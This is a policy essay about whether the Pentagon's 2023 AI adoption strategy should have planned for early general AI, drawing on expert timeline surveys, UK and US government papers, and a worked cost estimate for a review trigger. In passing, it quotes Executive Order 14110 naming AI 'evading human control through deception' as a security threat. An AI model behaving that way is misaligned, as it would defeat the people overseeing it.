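AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers in three surveys when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. It defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to consider feasibility, whether or not anybody adopted the machines, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. The standard is higher than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

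*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| Survey taken | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Available on 27 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | Yes |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | Yes |
| October 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | No |

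The 2023 survey was by far the largest. Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, offered each $50, and collected answers from 11 to 24 October. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15 per cent, and 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found none large enough to matter much.

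CDAO could not have used the results showing the thirteen-year drop, which were published in January 2024, two months after the strategy. In June 2023 the published record looked stable. The even-odds year had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from late 2019, also gives 2060 for machines able to do every or almost every human task. Within a small panel in that study, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. An official who read all of this would have concluded that researchers expected human-level AI in about 2060 and had not changed their forecast.

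The surveys also show how much the answers depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which they would give the milestone a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, and asked the other half how likely it was by certain years. Even odds were 17 years away by the first method and 34 by the second. A separate group was asked when machines could fully automate all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same question. They gave a 10 per cent chance by 2037 but even odds only by 2116, about 70 years later than for the milestone, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much.

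Other forecasters disagreed just as widely. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) notes that surveys taken between 2011 and 2022 gave dates from 2040 to 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while forecasts on some prediction platforms put AGI much sooner. On these platforms, the best known of which is Metaculus, members of the public post forecasts and build up a record of accuracy. 2023 work by Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues gives a reason for caution about all such numbers. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates in that work gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked.

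These dates were too unstable for any 2023 forecast to be used in a budget. The early end of the range still bears on the suspicion that short timelines were a sales pitch. Anthropic was no bolder than its field on this point, since the researchers surveyed in 2022 had given a 10 per cent chance of reaching a harder milestone by 2029, four years before Anthropic's date.

Some forecasts, including Legg's and Hassabis's, have since moved earlier, and the 2023 survey was far too cautious about mathematics. Its respondents gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050, 27 years away. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. This is the survey's most striking miss and is not representative of its 39 tasks, which also included wiring a new house.

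### What governments wrote in the same week

On 25 October 2023, eight days before the strategy's release, the UK government published its Annex A on future risks for a summit at Bletchley Park. Officials had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September, while the Department was clearing its strategy and preparing to release it. The experts' estimates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some did not think AGI was possible at all. Several people at frontier labs thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years.

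The British officials wrote five scenarios for 2030 instead of choosing among these dates, so that policymakers could test their plans against different futures. They also listed what existing models would need to become more general, including better memory, planning and accuracy, more autonomy, and some ability to improve themselves after release. They suggested that measuring progress on these abilities, which were signposts in RAND's terms, could give warning of worrying developments.

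*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the same summit, said that advanced general-purpose agents might arrive "in the not too distant future", but noted that experts disputed the timing. It also said that the agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops and failed at most tasks.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), is useful in a wide range of contexts, and can perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, took the term to mean highly capable general-purpose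 models such as GPT-4.

The White House set a threshold rather than a date for more capable models, much as Matheny had proposed in April. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The secretary of commerce was to replace these figures with better criteria and keep updating them. The amount of computing is only a rough proxy for ability, since better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, but anyone with the company's records can check it.

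The order also required the secretary of defense to complete a trial, within 180 days, of AI "such as large-language models" for finding and fixing flaws in government software. Three days after the order, the Department released a strategy that never mentions language models.

On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said that particular safety risks arose at the "frontier", meaning highly capable general-purpose models and some dangerous narrow ones. They wrote that people did not fully understand these models' capabilities, which were "therefore hard to predict", and that serious or even catastrophic harm was possible. On 2 November, the day the Pentagon launched its strategy, the UK government (2023) announced that leaders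 of several countries, again including the United States, had met AI companies and backed joint testing of next-generation models for national security risks.

None of these papers existed in June, so CDAO did not overlook them. They are more useful as evidence of what officials could write with roughly the same knowledge. They also addressed the dangers that companies' models might pose to everyone, whereas CDAO was trying to get useful software to its own staff.

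A fairer comparison is with a White House paper about adoption, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden issued a year later, on 24 October 2024. It covers how defence and intelligence agencies should use AI. On a White House press call the evening before, an official described its premise as being that language models and related systems were "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition".

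Like CDAO, the White House accepted that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but it drew a conclusion that CDAO had not. It said that the causes of recent progress, which were better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and larger training datasets, showed "little sign of abating", so AI might become more powerful and more general. If so, a shared, multi-purpose system might do many jobs better than separate tools built for each. The White House added that such systems often required different infrastructure, skills and ways of working from earlier kinds of AI. This is close to a direct criticism of the strategy's pyramid, which was designed for the AI of 2017.

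It also required the Pentagon to consider large-scale AI whenever it planned or renovated computing facilities, and to take steps that would let several agencies buy and share general-purpose systems. Agencies had to review their guidance on AI risks every year.

| Paper | Date | What it assumed about general-purpose models | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's strategy | Cleared 27 June 2023, released 2 November | Does not mention them | None |
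| UK government, Annex A | 25 October 2023 | They will almost certainly improve, in ways that are hard to foresee | Experts' dates for AGI, from 2025 to never |
| White House, executive order | 30 October 2023 | Some may threaten national security | No date, but a computing threshold |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Their abilities are hard to predict and may cause catastrophe | None |
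| White House, memorandum | 24 October 2024 | They may replace many separate tools | No date, but the causes of progress continue |

The memorandum came sixteen months after the strategy was cleared. Language models had improved a good deal by then, but the memorandum's argument did not depend on that progress. In March 2023, Anthropic had already made much the same case from computing power, algorithms and investment. None of the government papers in the table gives a year for AGI, and CDAO's strategy stands out only for not mentioning general-purpose models.

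### The case for leaving general capability out

CDAO's job was adoption, which meant organizing data, buying software and training people. Its staff had no special skill in predicting research. Other offices dealt with the longer term, and requiring every office in the department to form its own view of AGI would produce many bad forecasts and a lot of argument. If an official Pentagon plan had given a year for AGI, that date would also have drawn most of the attention, leaving less for the routine work the plan was for.

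The UK government observed that many experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies needed investors and users to believe their models were powerful. Independent experts generally could not inspect those models. The companies may have been sincere, and in Anthropic's case the wider field gave similar odds, but public officials must be able to justify a plan with evidence that outsiders can check.

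Experts also disagreed too much about when to expect AGI for any date to be useful in planning computer purchases or recruitment. An official who asked the fifty or so people consulted in Britain would have heard answers of 2025, 2070 and never.

Most importantly, much of what CDAO wanted was worth doing however AI developed. The UK government's *Frontier AI* listed as one limit of existing models that they were "generically competent" but lacked the detailed context of a particular organisation. Access to private data was one possible remedy, and CDAO's data work would have helped provide that access.

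Somebody at the Pentagon may have planned for AGI in secret, and a defender could argue that a public strategy would not show this. The 2024 memorandum has a classified annex, and Rounds told the April hearing that he had read a classified version of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's report. But the components had to carry out the public strategy, and most of their staff would never have seen a secret plan.

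These are good reasons for not naming a year, but weaker reasons for making no provision. Disagreement among experts was itself a reason to make some provision, because it meant that an early arrival was a real possibility. If they had all agreed on 2060, CDAO could safely have left the subject to its successors.

### Planning for the early tail

A forecast is a spread of possible dates, and the even-odds year is only its middle. Suppose that general capability is equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it has not arrived already. If the even-odds year is M years away, the chance that it arrives within T years is

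P = 1 − 2^(−T ÷ M)

In the 2022 survey the even-odds year was 38 years away. For the seven years to 2029 the formula gives

1 − 2^(−7 ÷ 38) ≈ 12%

which is close to the 10 per cent that the researchers gave. For the 2023 survey, with M at 24 years and T at four, it gives 11 per cent, again close to 10. The early tail is therefore what one would expect from people who think human-level AI is a long way off but don't know how far. To accept the late middle and reject the tail, a planner would need some reason to be sure that nothing would happen for decades.

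The Navier–Stokes result illustrates such a tail. With even odds 27 years away, the formula gives about a 7 per cent chance within three years. A planner who considered only the 27-year figure would have been badly surprised by the result.

The 10 per cent figure is an average of curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers, so it does not mean that a typical researcher gave 10 per cent. The average would be the same if one researcher in five gave even odds by 2029 and the rest gave no chance. CDAO would then have had to decide whether the minority was right, and it had no good way to do so. The question about occupations also produced a later date. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a 10 per cent chance of full automation within 20 years, or by 2036.

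For the Pentagon, though, both questions set the bar too high. A system that could do most of the desk work in a headquarters would upset the strategy's assumptions even if it could not repair a truck. Since a machine that does every task better than people can also do desk work,

P(desk work by 2029) ≥ P(every task by 2029) ≈ 10%

The strategy's effects would also extend into 2029. The 2018 AI strategy had lasted five years, and the first budget that planners could build around its replacement began in October 2025. Data centres and careers started with that money would continue into 2029.

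CDAO could have prepared for this with a review trigger, a signpost that obliges leaders to reconsider the plan. An invented example gives an idea of the cost. Each year, five people spend a month giving the newest commercial models 50 ordinary headquarters tasks, without adapting the models to any of them. If experienced officers accept half of the results, CDAO must bring the strategy to senior leaders within 60 days. From 2024 to 2029 this takes 30 person-months. With a 10 per cent chance that it is ever needed, it pays for itself if early warning would save more than

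30 ÷ 0.10 = 300 person-months, or 25 person-years

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 45,000 hours, or just under one minute for each of the Department's three million people. If the chance is 1 per cent instead of 10, as a sceptic might think, the required saving rises to nine minutes each. The case for a trigger therefore hardly depends on who was right about the timeline.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which take up senior leaders' time and make them less likely to listen to the next warning. It also assumes that people can agree on whether the event has happened. The UK government expected disputes over whether a given system counted as AGI, which is a good reason to base a trigger on particular tasks rather than on AGI.

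A more serious objection is that leaders might have ignored the trigger. CDAO had already promised to review the strategy every year, and no results from those reviews are public. A trigger is harder to ignore than a general promise, because anyone who knows the test result can ask why the meeting has not taken place, but it cannot make leaders change their minds. Two and a half years after the Department cleared the strategy, Congress passed a law requiring senior officials to forecast AI's development.

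CDAO would not have needed a new organisation for any of this. The Department of Defense had arranged for the annual review to go to the CDAO Council, whose members were deputies from the military departments, the combatant commands and the main Pentagon offices. On some issues the council could recommend decisions to the boards that advised the deputy secretary. The Department had also promised further appendices to the strategy. CDAO could therefore have added a trigger after November 2023, when the labs' shorter timelines were public, without reopening the text it had cleared in June.
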